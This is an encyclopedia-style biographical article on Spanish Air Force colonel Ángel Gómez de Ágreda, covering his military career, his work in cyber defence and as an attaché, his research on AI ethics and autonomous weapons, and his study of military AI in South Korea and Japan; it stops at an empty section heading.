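# Ángel Gómez de Ágreda: Spanish Air Force Colonel and Strategic Analyst

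## Air force career, cyber defence and diplomatic postings

Ángel Gómez de Ágreda is a colonel of the Spanish Air and Space Force, now in the reserve (no longer on active service but not yet retired), who writes about technology, war and international politics. On active service, Gómez de Ágreda flew transport aircraft, taught at the armed forces' joint college, ran the cooperation section of the Joint Cyber Defence Command, headed geopolitical analysis at the Ministry of Defence and served as defence attaché in South Korea and Japan. Gómez de Ágreda also has a doctorate on the ethics of artificial intelligence and has written two books for general readers, *Mundo Orwell* (2019) and *Un mundo falaz* (2026).

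The most recent description is in *Ángel Gómez de Ágreda* (2026), an interview the Spanish online newspaper El Plural published on 13 September. It introduces him as a colonel in the reserve and an expert in geopolitics. Editorial Ariel's February press sheet for *Un mundo falaz* (2026) adds cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and cognitive warfare to his specialities.

There is also some evidence that he worked in business. *Evolución y tendencias del uso de la inteligencia artificial en la guerra* (León, Ramírez and Gómez, 2025) discusses AI in hybrid warfare, which mixes military force with other means such as disinformation. Its title page identifies the third author as Ángel Gómez, an air force colonel with "(R)" after the rank, and director of Europavia Middle East. The identification is uncertain because the name is shortened and Gómez is a very common surname, but the rank, service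 and subject all fit, so this is probably the same officer. Editorial Ariel does not mention the job five months later, and it is unclear whether it lasted into 2026.

### Pilot, parachutist and staff officer

Two biographical notes from 2019 give the best outline of Gómez de Ágreda's early career. One accompanies his essay *I-ntentando e-xplicar lo que significa la ciberseguridad* in the magazine *Tribuna Norteamericana*. The other accompanies his article *Tecnologías digitales y los riesgos de la cibernética en la seguridad nacional* in a Dominican journal of security studies. Neither gives years for his flying career, so the order of events within it is uncertain.

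Both notes describe Gómez de Ágreda as a transport pilot and *paracaidista*, which can mean either a paratrooper or a sport parachutist. The units in the first note are the air force's parachute display team (PAPEA), which he led for a time, and the national parachuting team. Neither is an airborne combat unit, so "parachutist" is the safer translation.

Gómez de Ágreda took part in four missions abroad: two in the former Yugoslavia, one in Afghanistan and one in the Sahel. The colonel holds diplomas in flight safety from the Spanish air force, the US Air Force and the University of Southern California, as well as a diploma in military logistics.

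The staff diploma matters most for his later career. It qualifies an officer for staff work, which is preparing the plans and studies that commanders use to make decisions. Every post that follows involves staff work or something close to it.

Gómez de Ágreda held a teaching post in the Department of Strategy and International Relations at CESEDEN, Spain's national defence college. It is the main college shared by the army, navy and air force. It runs advanced courses for officers, researches security and defence, and tries to interest the public in both.

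Gómez de Ágreda has a master's degree in terrorism from the Universidad Internacional de La Rioja and another in European security and defence policy. The second degree appears in Editorial Ariel's biography but in neither of the 2019 notes, so he may have earned it after the first.

### The Joint Cyber Defence Command

Gómez de Ágreda then became head of the Cooperation Section on the staff of the Joint Cyber Defence Command (Mando Conjunto de Ciberdefensa, MCCD). He took the post sometime after the command was created in February 2013 and had left by the second half of 2019.

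The Ministerio de Defensa created the command through *Orden Ministerial 10/2013, de 19 de febrero* (2013). The ministry put it under the Chief of the Defence Staff and reserved its leadership for a general or an admiral. The first commander was an air force brigadier general, Carlos Gómez López de Medina, who served until July 2018. The command was mainly responsible for the armed forces' networks, though the ministry could assign it others. The ministry also argued that it had to contribute to the country's cybersecurity beyond purely military systems.

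In the same order, the ministry defined military cyber defence to include protecting both the systems commanders use to direct their forces and the information in those systems. The definition also covered "exploitation" and "response", meaning getting information out of other systems and acting against them where necessary. The command's nine tasks included keeping critical services running during an attack, analysing attacks afterwards, training personnel, and responding to aggression legitimately and proportionately.

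Two of the command's nine tasks come closest to a cooperation chief's work. The command had to represent the ministry in military cyber defence, in Spain and abroad, and cooperate with Spain's national incident response centres and with military ones in other countries. These centres are teams that detect attacks on a network, work out how the attackers got in and help to remove them. When the defence staff set out its organisation at the end of 2015, the command's staff had six sections, including one for this work called Cooperation and Representation.

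A military command needs such a section because it sees only part of any attack. Attackers may route their traffic through several countries and may exploit a flaw in software that banks and hospitals also run. The first useful warning can therefore come from a civilian agency or a foreign army, and it comes faster if the people involved already know each other and have agreed on what they may share.

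Gómez de Ágreda used the case of Estonia to discuss the value and limits of such cooperation in the 2019 article on national security. In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic for more than two weeks, until the pages of hospitals, banks and transport services stopped responding. The attack ultimately came from Russia, though Gómez de Ágreda notes that nobody has proved that the Kremlin organised it. Estonia afterwards promoted a NATO centre for cooperation in cyber defence and set up "digital embassies", which keep copies of the state's critical data in other countries.

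According to the article, this second remedy may work for a country of 1.3 million people but would be much harder for a larger one to copy. The article adds that it does not really restore a state's independence, because the state then relies on allies with whom it happens to be on good terms at the time. That reservation is notable from a former head of cooperation. Spain published its first national cybersecurity strategy in 2013, six years after the attack on Estonia, and was still among the first countries to have one.

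In Fundación Pablo VI's February 2020 interview *La guerra tecnológica es más que una distopía*, Gómez de Ágreda said that nobody is ever entirely ready for a cyberwar, but that Spain had excellent professionals, though only a few. He said their work was to train the rest of the armed forces, work with and learn from allies and industry, and do enough research to be reasonably self-reliant.

The Ministerio de Defensa's *Orden DEF/710/2020, de 27 de julio* (2020) merged the command with the office that ran the military's information and telecommunications systems to form the Joint Cyberspace Command.

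### Geopolitical analysis at the ministry

Gómez de Ágreda next headed the Geopolitical Analysis Area of the Secretariat General for Defence Policy (SEGENPOL), a post that Editorial Ariel describes as chief geopolitical analyst at the Ministry of Defence. The area belonged to a division for coordination and for studies in security and defence. The job was therefore outside the operational chain of command. Analysts there study international developments for the people who draw up defence policy.

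In his 2019 article, which dates from this period, Gómez de Ágreda argues that controlling physical borders is no longer enough for sovereignty, because so much of what a country owns and knows now moves through networks that private companies have built. He argues that governments should therefore concentrate on protecting critical infrastructure and services, which helps the nation survive, and on securing citizens' data, which protects the citizens themselves and lays the ground for economic development.

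### Defence attaché in Seoul, and the question of Japan

A defence attaché is an officer who represents the defence ministry at an embassy. According to the Ministerio de Defensa's *Defense Attaché Office*, a page about the Spanish office for the United States and Canada, the attaché speaks for the ministry on defence policy, advises the ambassadors, arranges joint activities with the other country's authorities and promotes cooperation between the two defence industries. In Seoul, a single Spanish officer acts as military, naval and air attaché.

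Gómez de Ágreda took up the posting after his job as an analyst, which he still held in the second half of 2019. The posting had ended by April 2025. By then *관련 기관* ("related institutions"), the Ministerio de Asuntos Exteriores' directory of Spanish offices in Seoul, listed another colonel, Francisco Javier Hidalgo Rivero, as defence attaché.

Gómez de Ágreda's role in Japan is less clear. Editorial Ariel lists him as former attaché "in South Korea and Japan", but in October 2024 the journalist Luis Ayllón reported that Spain was about to open a defence attaché's office in Tokyo and would have a military attaché in Japan for the first time. Spain's existing offices in the region were in Beijing, Seoul and Manila.

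Both statements can be true if the attaché who lived in Seoul was also responsible for Japan. Spain organises some of its offices this way, including the one for the United States and Canada. Ayllón would then mean the first attaché with an office in Tokyo, and the publisher would mean the countries Gómez de Ágreda covered. Much can also depend on the formal title. Until April 2022, for example, someone at the Japanese embassy in Madrid dealt with military affairs, but Japan did not count that person as a defence attaché.

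The Seoul directory's omission of Japan is consistent with this reading. The April 2025 version is later than the announcement about Tokyo, so Japan may already have passed to the new office.

Gómez de Ágreda was probably responsible for Japan from Seoul, rather than moving to Tokyo to open the office there, although only a record of the appointment would confirm this. If the Ángel Gómez of the 2025 paper is the same person, he had left active service and joined a company within eleven months of Ayllón's report, which is very little time to set up an office and serve a normal tour.

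Ayllón's report also gives examples of the work such an attaché handles. In August 2024 a Japanese training squadron visited Valencia, the first such visit to the port. That summer Spanish, French and German military aircraft crossed the Pacific together on a series of exercises, stopping in Japan, the Philippines and Malaysia. Ayllón's military sources expected an attaché in Tokyo to make it easier to send Spanish ships and aircraft to the region.

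### Writing alongside the postings

Gómez de Ágreda was publishing long before leaving active service, and had written about a hundred articles and book contributions by 2019. *Mundo Orwell* came out that year, when the colonel was also a doctoral student at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. By early 2020 Gómez de Ágreda sat on the expert committee of a permanent seminar on the digital footprint set up by the Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation in Madrid. Gómez de Ágreda was later one of the four editors of the collective volume *Desinformación y defensa* (Aguado, de Haro de San Mateo and colleagues, 2024). *Un mundo falaz* followed in February 2026.

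In his essay in *Tribuna Norteamericana*, Gómez de Ágreda describes himself as one of the "digital immigrants", people who learned to write with a pencil before they used a keyboard. He warns that this generation often mistakenly applies the rules of the physical world to the digital one.

Much of this writing deals with cognitive warfare, the attempt to gain advantage in a conflict by changing what people perceive, believe and decide. Revista Española de Defensa (2024), the defence ministry's magazine, explains that it appeals to states because they can pursue strategic aims without the risks and costs of military action. The techniques exploit mental shortcuts like those the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described, such as anchoring, the habit of relying too much on the first information one receives. The ministry's 2020 order had already named the cognitive domain, alongside cyberspace,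 as an area in which the armed forces operate.

Gómez de Ágreda's own definitions of war are more sweeping and not entirely consistent. In the 2019 essay, he starts from the conventional definition of war as a confrontation between states that reaches a certain threshold of violence. He sets aside whether digital tools count as weapons and argues that war has moved into stories and feelings and now takes place inside people. In the 2020 interview with the Fundación Pablo VI, he dropped the threshold and described war as a contest of wills, so altering someone's will can count as an act of war even without violence. In his view, such a war never stops, and eventually nobody can tell it from peace.

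The later definition explains why the colonel takes disinformation so seriously. It also makes war a very broad concept, since advertisers and election campaigns try to change people's wills too. For the term to be useful to a defence ministry, its definition must keep some link to a conflict between identifiable opponents.

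## Research on AI ethics and autonomous weapons

Gómez de Ágreda is also concerned with the human will in his academic work. In three texts from 2020 and 2021, he argues that the rules diplomats have drafted for weapons that choose their own targets are a good starting point for the ethics of all artificial intelligence, because they protect people's ability to decide for themselves.

### What weapons ethics can offer civilian AI

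Most AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A powered exoskeleton, for example, can help a disabled person walk again or make a soldier stronger and faster. Yet most codes of AI ethics largely ignore military uses. In *Ethics of autonomous weapons systems and its applicability to any AI systems* (*Telecommunications Policy*, 2020), Gómez de Ágreda asked whether the ethics of military autonomous systems should also cover any AI that could serve the same purposes.

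A lethal autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, and Gómez de Ágreda's article uses a wider one that includes weapons needing limited human intervention. A drone that finds its own targets but needs an operator to approve each strike might therefore count under his definition but not under the narrower one.

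Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep enough understanding and influence over a weapon to answer for its use. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in April 2013, according to *Etica y control humano significativo en SALAS* (2024), a paper from ACAMI, Spain's academy of military sciences and arts. Diplomats use it at the UN in Geneva, where a group of governmental experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The US Department of Defense uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgement", since the appropriate level could sometimes be very low.

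Gómez de Ágreda surveyed existing codes and picked out six principles that most of them share: beneficence, human dignity, privacy, human autonomy, fairness and explainability. Rutger Doting and Zeger Mouw, who published a summary of the article, explain how each applies to civilian and military systems.

Explainability, the ability to give the reason for a particular decision, matters equally in both. Privacy, which here means accessing and processing data carefully, is the basis for the other principles. Autonomy concerns how much of a decision a person still makes. In a weapon, this means whether a person or a machine pulls the trigger, although the machine may still influence a person who formally decides. Dignity concerns whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine choose who dies. Beneficence can count for or against a weapon. A system might predict targets better than a person,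 but one that offers only "go" or "no go" could escalate a situation.

Fairness transfers less well from civilian codes to the military version because its meaning changes. In civilian codes it means that decisions rest on unbiased data, whereas in the military version it means proportionate use of force. A targeting system could have unbiased data and still cause disproportionate harm.

The article concludes that most of the principles apply to any human use of AI if people understand how the algorithms work and retain enough control. Under these conditions, a person remains morally responsible for both civilian and military uses. Gómez de Ágreda considers a freeze on research neither possible nor desirable, but he does not want to leave things as they are.

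Much of the AI now in use would fail the condition about understanding if it were read strictly, because developers of large neural networks often cannot explain in detail why a system produced a given output. Most of it would pass on a looser reading that required only knowing how a system usually behaves and where it goes wrong.

### An ethics for the hybrid ecosystem

Gómez de Ágreda next extended the argument from weapons to the whole environment in which people live, both physical and digital. He wrote *Hacia una ética del ecosistema híbrido del espacio físico y el ciberespacio* with Claudio Feijóo, a telecommunications engineer and economist who also supervised his doctorate. The article appeared in *Ética y revolución digital* (2021), an issue of *Diecisiete*, a journal about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

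The two authors argue that the first two industrial revolutions changed people's tools but not the people themselves or the things they acted on. Digital technology started in the same way, with word processors replacing typewriters, but it eventually created a place where people spend part of their social lives. Gómez de Ágreda calls the resulting merged physical and digital setting a "hybrid ecosystem". People live in both parts at once, so their ethical and legal rules have to work in both.

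They also hold that ethics and law apply only to human beings. In their view, AI, neuroscience and biotechnology are disruptive less because they can act on the world than because they can change how people perceive it. They compare the rules for this new world to an instruction manual. People who write it during the design can choose the world they want, but if they wait until afterwards, they can only describe the one they got.

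Gómez de Ágreda and Feijóo sort AI by what it acts on to see which rules already exist. "Hard-AI" acts on physical things and includes robots and most autonomous weapons. "Soft-AI" acts on software and information, and "Bio-AI" acts on living systems through the senses and the nervous system. They point out that military ethics had dealt only with Hard-AI that can kill. Gómez de Ágreda returned to classification in *Taxonomía de la inteligencia artificial en el entorno cognitivo de los conflictos* (2023), written with Flores Vivar and Gómez-López.

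The paper then covers ten principles that the UN expert group set out in 2018. Several are legal principles, which hold that international humanitarian law (the limits on what armies may do in war) applies fully to autonomous weapons, that states must check whether a new weapon would be illegal, and that legal responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Others are practical, such as guarding against hackers and terrorists, assessing risks during design and testing, and not describing the technology as if it were human. The group also wanted to protect peaceful uses of the technology and to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

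From this list Gómez de Ágreda and Feijóo draw seven lessons that they think apply well beyond weapons:

- People remain responsible, however much autonomy they give a machine.
- People must supervise every phase of development and use, as well as the final decision.
- Everyone in the chain of control shares responsibility for unlawful use.
- Developers and users should take precautions against possible unlawful uses.
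- They should also prepare for the unwanted effects of security failures.
- Treating robots as if they were people carries an emotional risk.
- Restrictions should interfere as little as possible with peaceful and beneficial development.

The authors found no ethical codes specifically for technology that replaces the senses or alters thinking, only general ones for AI, so they base their argument on freedom. People make choices based on what they believe is true, and those beliefs increasingly come from screens, where platforms filter what each user sees. A screen still leaves some distance, because viewers know the message comes from outside and have to interpret it. Virtual reality or a direct link to the brain could remove that distance, and people might then accept the message as their own experience.

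Whoever controls such a device could change what people choose without changing anything in the physical world. The authors accept that many of these devices will do good, for example by restoring lost sight or hearing. But they describe altering perceptions as a weapon more than a tool, because Gómez de Ágreda sees war as a contest of wills, a view the article traces to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz.

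The Diecisiete article concludes that ethical principles should depend on how a technology affects people, individually and collectively, and not on its technical features. It identifies freedom as the main value at stake and argues that dignity depends on whether people can still exercise their own judgement, not on whether a system is lethal.

In the debate on autonomous weapons, dignity often refers to the wrong done to a person whom a machine selects for death. Gómez de Ágreda and Feijóo extend the idea from that victim to anyone whose choices a machine influences. This is the boldest and least secure step in their argument. Their principle can now cover advertising and virtual reality, but it no longer explains why killing by machine seems a special kind of wrong.

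### The doctoral thesis and a worked example

In his doctoral thesis, *Ética del ecosistema híbrido cognitivo entre el espacio físico y el ciberespacio*, Gómez de Ágreda (2021) extracted the principles common to more than a hundred codes of AI ethics and combined this survey with the idea of the hybrid ecosystem. He wrote the thesis for a doctorate in engineering at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's school of industrial engineering.

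The abstract does not explain how Gómez de Ágreda chose and compared the codes, and both choices affect the result. Codes whose writers borrowed from one another will be more alike than codes written independently, and a selection drawn mostly from a few countries might miss values that matter elsewhere. Looking for principles common to every code also tends to leave only very general ideas, though the six principles in the 2020 article needed support from only most of the codes.

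Gómez de Ágreda mainly criticizes the codes for setting out principles for each technology separately and neglecting the society that results from using these technologies. One chapter of his thesis addresses military use through lethal autonomous weapons, as the most extreme application of AI. Besides the threat that weapons pose to life, he sees a threat to freedom in the manipulation of perceptions and emotions, which companies and political actors already exploit. He argues that their advertising techniques carry over directly to military and intelligence work, and that people's growing dependence on devices attached to the body makes the manipulation harder to notice.

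An invented example illustrates the argument. An online platform helps a shop sell running shoes by collecting data on what its users read and buy, dividing them into groups, testing several advertisements on each group and keeping the ones that sell best. An army could use the same software to persuade reservists in a rival country to ignore a call-up. It might show one group messages about what will happen to their families while they are away, and another group messages about incompetent commanders. The campaign would injure nobody and would not change the military situation on the ground.

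Gómez de Ágreda's approach covers this campaign because the army is trying to change the reservists' will, while the UN principles for autonomous weapons do not, because no weapon selects or attacks anyone. The seven lessons then apply fairly easily. The officer who ordered the campaign and the analysts who ran it are responsible for it. Somebody has to supervise the choice of groups as well as the final messages. The platform's designers should have considered this kind of misuse when they designed the software.

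The shop is the harder case because its advertisements also aim to change what people want, and by the same method. If only the effect on people's freedom matters, the two campaigns differ only in degree. To distinguish them, the theory needs another test, such as whether the message is false, whether the sender is hidden, or whether the message exploits a weakness that the person would not want others to use.

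### How far the comparison holds

The lessons about responsibility carry over best. A self-driving car can kill someone without any person having decided that it should, which raises much the same question as a weapon does about who is responsible for the death. The need for supervision throughout development also carries over, because engineers who choose a system's training data limit what its later users, whether soldiers or doctors, can understand or correct. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) likewise look for threats to human agency across a system's whole life cycle.

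Other parts do not transfer. Humanitarian law is written for armed conflict, in which soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, and it allows some harm to civilians if the expected military advantage is large enough. A hospital or a bank cannot justify harm in this way. Human control also has to take a different form, because an operator can approve each strike but nobody can individually approve the millions of recommendations a platform makes in a day. People have to exercise control through the platform's design, limits on its use and later checks.

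According to the 2021 texts, very different systems can reduce people's ability to decide for themselves. This is a good reason to apply shared principles to civilian and military systems that have that effect, though many ordinary uses of AI do not. Dual use alone is a weaker reason for applying the same rules. A kitchen knife can serve as a weapon, but cooks do not need the rules that soldiers follow.

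*Taming the Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, raises a similar question from the military side, asking why ethical principles for AI cannot cover both civilian and military uses if the technology itself can have both. Technology companies accept the need for ethics codes, but it is unclear whether the same norms should govern civilian and military work. The article attributes the companies' reluctance to set strict standards for military AI research partly to this uncertainty.

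The rules for autonomous weapons are unfinished. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported that the treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reported that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

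The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate to begin drafting as a significant step forward, but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots was disappointed. Three days before the conference ended, the International Committee of the Red Cross was still warning states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to act to preserve meaningful human control. For now, anyone who applies the weapons principles to other AI is using a text that does not bind even the states that drafted it.

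### OdiseIA

Outside the university and the armed forces, Gómez de Ágreda was also a founding member of OdiseIA, the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence. OdiseIA is an independent non-profit association of companies, universities, other institutions and individuals. It launched on 17 September 2019 as the first observatory of its kind in Spain, according to the Fundación Pablo VI, whose director general joined OdiseIA's board.

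Gómez de Ágreda was also on the founding board, as an expert in cybersecurity. Other members included Richard Benjamins of the telephone company Telefónica, the computer scientist Asunción Gómez, and the journalist and lecturer Idoia Salazar, who became president.

The observatory set out to do research, advise companies and public bodies, and publicise good practice. Gómez de Ágreda took part in the event at the Universidad CEU San Pablo where OdiseIA presented its plans for 2020. The Fundación Pablo VI noted in its account of the event that only one of the 35 companies in Spain's main share index discussed AI ethics in its annual report.

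Within OdiseIA, Gómez de Ágreda directed the security area, according to the author's note in Diecisiete.

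## Studies of technology in war and of East Asian defence

Besides writing on ethics, Gómez de Ágreda has studied how armed forces use new technology in practice. His most detailed work on this is a chapter on AI in the defence of South Korea and Japan. It appeared in *La inteligencia artificial en la geopolítica y los conflictos* (2024), a volume from the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos and number 226 in the Spanish defence ministry's Cuadernos de Estrategia series. The ministry published the volume, but the opinions are the authors' own. He says he chose these two countries because he had direct experience of them.

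### The security problems

About half of South Korea's population lives in the Seoul area, and the capital is less than 30 km from the border with North Korea, so the army would have almost no time to react to an attack. The demilitarised zone is 250 km long and 4 km wide, and guarding it takes up a large part of the army's resources. North Korea has nuclear weapons, and it has dug tunnels under the zone and sent drones over it. South Korean men have to serve in the military for up to two years, yet the South has fewer than half the troops that the North can mobilise.

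Japan is an archipelago with three nuclear-armed neighbours: China, Russia and North Korea. Hackers also often target it. The US National Security Agency discovered that an intruder from China had been active inside Japan's defence networks since 2020. North Korean hackers steal cryptocurrency from Japanese companies and individuals, and the money helps pay for the weapons that threaten Japan.

Both countries also have very low birth rates. The number of 20-year-old men available for service in South Korea will fall from 332,000 in 2019 to about 120,000 in 2043, according to Song's *병역자원 33만→12만* (2026). Gómez de Ágreda considers this shortage a main reason for both countries' interest in machines that need fewer people and reduce casualties. South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, likewise called AI an essential part of military strength as troop numbers decline, in the ministry's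 *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025).

### Strategies and programmes

Gómez de Ágreda relies mainly on government documents and news reports. For the Korean army he also uses a lecture that one of its generals gave in Seoul in September 2022. His account allows this comparison:

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Official documents | Defence white paper (February 2023), national security strategy (June 2023), Defense Innovation 4.0 | National security and defence strategies (2022), defence white paper (2023) |
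| Spending figures | None for military AI | 1 trillion yen for uncrewed vehicles and up to 8 trillion for operations across several domains, including space and cyberspace, in 2023–27 |
| Main project | Army Tiger, which combines soldiers and machines | Drones that accompany the next fighter aircraft |
| Autonomy | Full autonomy as an open goal | Concern about relying too much on machines |
| AI in cyber defence | Detecting odd behaviour on networks and predicting attacks | Countering enemy cyberattacks |
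| Foreign partners | Mainly the United States | The United States, Britain, Italy and Australia |

Japan has budgeted a trillion yen for uncrewed vehicles, ten times the amount for the previous five years. This spending is a better guide to Japan's priorities than its 2023 white paper, which rarely mentions AI by name.

The contrast over autonomy is less certain. South Korea's white paper describes three stages of weapon, from remotely operated through semi-autonomous to fully autonomous. To show that Japan is cautious, Gómez de Ágreda cites a news report on draft guidelines for AI in general, which is weak evidence about Japan's armed forces. South Korea's army also still leaves the decision to fire to an officer, at least in public. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes an exercise in October 2026 in which an AI system recommended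 weapons and a battalion commander gave the order.

Several Korean projects deal with the border. One surveillance system combines ordinary and infrared cameras with microphones. Wild animals in the demilitarised zone set off many false alarms, so software compares the images and sounds to determine whether something is an intruder. For the tunnels, the company Hanwha is developing a team of robots that can map an unknown passage in three dimensions without satellite navigation. The robots drop radio relays as they go to stay in contact with the operator and each other.

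Army Tiger is more ambitious. It is an experimental infantry brigade, with added tanks, artillery and engineers, that tests new equipment and new ways of fighting. Soldiers in wheeled armoured vehicles are to work with armed drones, four-legged robots and uncrewed vehicles on one network, while AI helps commanders decide faster. The plan's designers want the army to do more than its old tasks with newer machines.

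The most important idea in Japan is the "loyal wingman", a drone that flies with and supports a crewed fighter. Japan is developing its next fighter with Britain and Italy, but in December 2023 it began joint research with the United States on the AI for these drones.

These plans and budgets are official policy. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, are the source of the chapter's list of seven ways AI could help Japan, such as faster planning and less wasted ammunition. Other claims are Gómez de Ágreda's own, such as his view that North and South Korea are closer in military technology than their economies would suggest, though he admits that little is certain about the North's research.

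### The need for faster procurement

Gómez de Ágreda argues that armed forces take far too long to design and buy equipment. Digital technology changes so fast that a weapon can be out of date before troops receive it. He regards a new supply model as an operational necessity as well as a way to save money. He adds that armies must change their doctrine just as quickly to get the full benefit of what they buy.

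His example is South Korea's "rapid acquisition", part of the Defense Innovation 4.0 plan. It simplifies contracting, and a dedicated institute manages it. Gómez de Ágreda approves of the institute because shorter procedures leave more room for waste and corruption and so need their own controls. He presents the problem as common to South Korea and Japan but gives no Japanese equivalent. The closest is a proposed agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but it would do research, not purchasing.

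South Korea's procurement agency still finds the normal route too slow. Kim (2026), in *"Korea's Defense Industry Is Irreplaceable" Declaration*, reports that in August 2026 the agency asked for a new law on advanced weapons and promised faster pilot projects for AI and uncrewed systems. This supports the chapter's diagnosis but also suggests that the mechanism Gómez de Ágreda praised did not go far enough.

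The chapter concludes that three pressures push both countries towards military AI. The shortage of recruits favours autonomous machines. Having three nuclear powers nearby favours using AI in decision-making, because each country needs to anticipate an attack, not just react to it. Constant cyberattacks threaten both their intellectual property and their control over their own forces. In their favour, both countries have excellent digital industries and American support, and the danger is too close for them to be complacent. Gómez de Ágreda also says that the Japanese public favours stronger defences, though not necessarily paying for them.

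### What has changed since 2024

Army Tiger has changed most. The chapter gave 2027 as the target date, but the army has since expanded the programme into Army TIGER+, which is meant to transform the whole force by 2040, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026). The wider aim partly explains the later date, but progress has also been slow. The army formed its first squad of soldiers and machines only in July 2026, and Bahk reports that it will test the idea with a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028. A complete brigade of the kind the general described is therefore unlikely by 2027.

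South Korea has also expanded other plans. Song reports that the government hopes to cut the number of border guards from about 22,000 to 6,000 by around 2040, if reviews at each stage show that this is safe. AI would monitor the fence and mobile troops would respond to alarms. The ministry also wants more than 20,000 cheap drones by 2030. The 2023 white paper had proposed a Defence AI Centre. Jhoo (2026) reports in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* that the ministry opened the first of five regional AI hubs in October 2026, where researchers will train robots for mine clearance and bomb disposal.

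Japan is replacing the 2022 strategies on which the chapter relied. Sina Military's *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, says that AI will be central to the new versions and that a draft plan includes more than 50,000 uncrewed systems. The government hopes to finish by 18 December 2026, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Japan's 2026 defence white paper also has a new section on AI and drones, according to News On Japan's *Japan Defense White Paper Highlights AI and Drone Warfare*.

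### Does technology change war?

In an essay on technology and war published by the University of Navarra's law faculty in January 2024, Gómez de Ágreda argued that few weapons systems survive for long in today's wars. He predicted that armies would therefore buy inexpensive platforms in large numbers and accept losing many of them.

The essay's main argument is more sceptical about technology. Gómez de Ágreda thinks technology changes the setting of war and makes war far more complex, but does not alter how weapons physically kill and destroy. Nor, in his view, does it make destruction more effective, because every advance meets a counter. He sees this as the latest round in the old contest between spear and shield.

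Gómez de Ágreda expects directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, to be among the best defences against hypersonic missiles, which fly at five or more times the speed of sound. Technologies for concealment and surveillance also compete. Stealth aircraft and new camouflage materials make forces harder to detect, while better radars, like those on Spain's F-100 frigates, make them easier to find.

He illustrates how the setting has changed with the American attack on Syria's Shayrat air base in April 2017. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles, at 1.4 million dollars each, at a base of no great value. News of the attack had leaked the day before, so the Syrians had time to evacuate. In his view, the attack was meant much more to send a message to several audiences than to cause damage.

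The war in Ukraine is a good test of the argument, because both armies have had years to respond to each other's drones. Japan's white paper, as News On Japan summarises it, describes large numbers of cheap drones attacking together with missiles. The drones use up the defenders' ammunition and attention, so the missiles are more likely to get through. At the front, operators fly small drones straight into vehicles and soldiers. Armies responded by jamming the radio link. By 2025 both sides were also flying drones on long optical fibres, which carry the signal and cannot be jammed. They hung nets over roads and used drones to bring down other drones.

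This fits the idea of advance and counter well, and explosives still cause most of the deaths, but the new weapons may nonetheless be more effective. A counter helps only if the defender can afford enough of it and has it in the right place, so an army that shoots down a cheap drone with an expensive missile may still be losing.

Gómez de Ágreda makes a similar point in his own account of the Nagorno-Karabakh war. Azerbaijan used drones to destroy Armenian air-defence radars, a task that once required very expensive aircraft and put their crews at great risk. Armenia had no adequate countermeasure in time, even if one existed in principle.

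The use of lasers against hypersonic missiles is still a forecast. In the October exercise, a South Korean laser set a drone on fire, but a drone overhead is a much easier target than a hypersonic missile.

Gómez de Ágreda also doubted that the war in Ukraine would be the model for future wars, since both sides mostly used adapted commercial products and little of the latest technology. Planners in East Asia have taken the war more seriously as a model. Japan's defence ministry draws lessons from it, and The Straits Times describes South Korean troops training to cross a drone "kill zone", an area where drones can hit almost anything that moves.

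Most of the essay is opinion, but Gómez de Ágreda presents one idea, "intelligentised warfare", as official Chinese doctrine. He describes it as an attempt to influence rival leaders' emotions and motives so that they act as Beijing wants. One of his reasons for taking it seriously, that the Chinese are too pragmatic to waste time on fantasies, is weak.

### A classification of AI in conflict

Influence of this kind also features in the 2023 article that Gómez de Ágreda wrote with Jesús Miguel Flores Vivar and Jacinto Gómez-López, both of the Universidad Complutense de Madrid. Flores Vivar and colleagues classify military AI by what people use it for and leave aside how the technology works. They propose four categories:

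- **Presenting information for decisions.** Software turns large amounts of data into something a commander can use, such as a shared map of the battlefield.
- **Producing content to influence people.** An example is a realistic fake video. The content may be true or false, and the audience may be the enemy or one's own side.
- **Acting directly on human perception.** Virtual and augmented reality are early examples, and devices that connect to the nervous system may follow.
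- **Guiding or supporting weapons and other vehicles.** This runs from unarmed supply vehicles to weapons that choose their own targets.

A single operation can involve all four categories. For example, a drone finds its own way to an enemy position and films it, software adds the position to a map, a soldier sees the map through augmented-reality goggles, and a press officer edits the footage for the public. The goggles fit both the first and third categories, so the classification works better as a checklist than as a set of mutually exclusive categories. The authors say that it is open to further branches.

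They reviewed codes of ethics, research on AI and war, and the security strategies and military doctrines of the main countries to find how armed forces use AI. They chose texts by subject, journal quality and the authors' expertise. They did not report how many documents they read or check whether other people would sort the examples in the same way.

They cite official national strategies and use Japan's as a recent example of the fading line between war and national security. The classification is their own, as is their view that all four categories deserve similar treatment. That view is in line with the 2021 article that Gómez de Ágreda wrote with Feijóo.

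The article also points out that crude fakes and memes remain very common even though better tools exist, and concludes that understanding the audience's weaknesses matters more than advanced technology. The popularity of crude fakes shows that they are easy to make and share, but not that they change anyone's mind. The article itself accepts that the effect of influence campaigns in American elections is still unclear.

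## Two books on technology, manipulation and power

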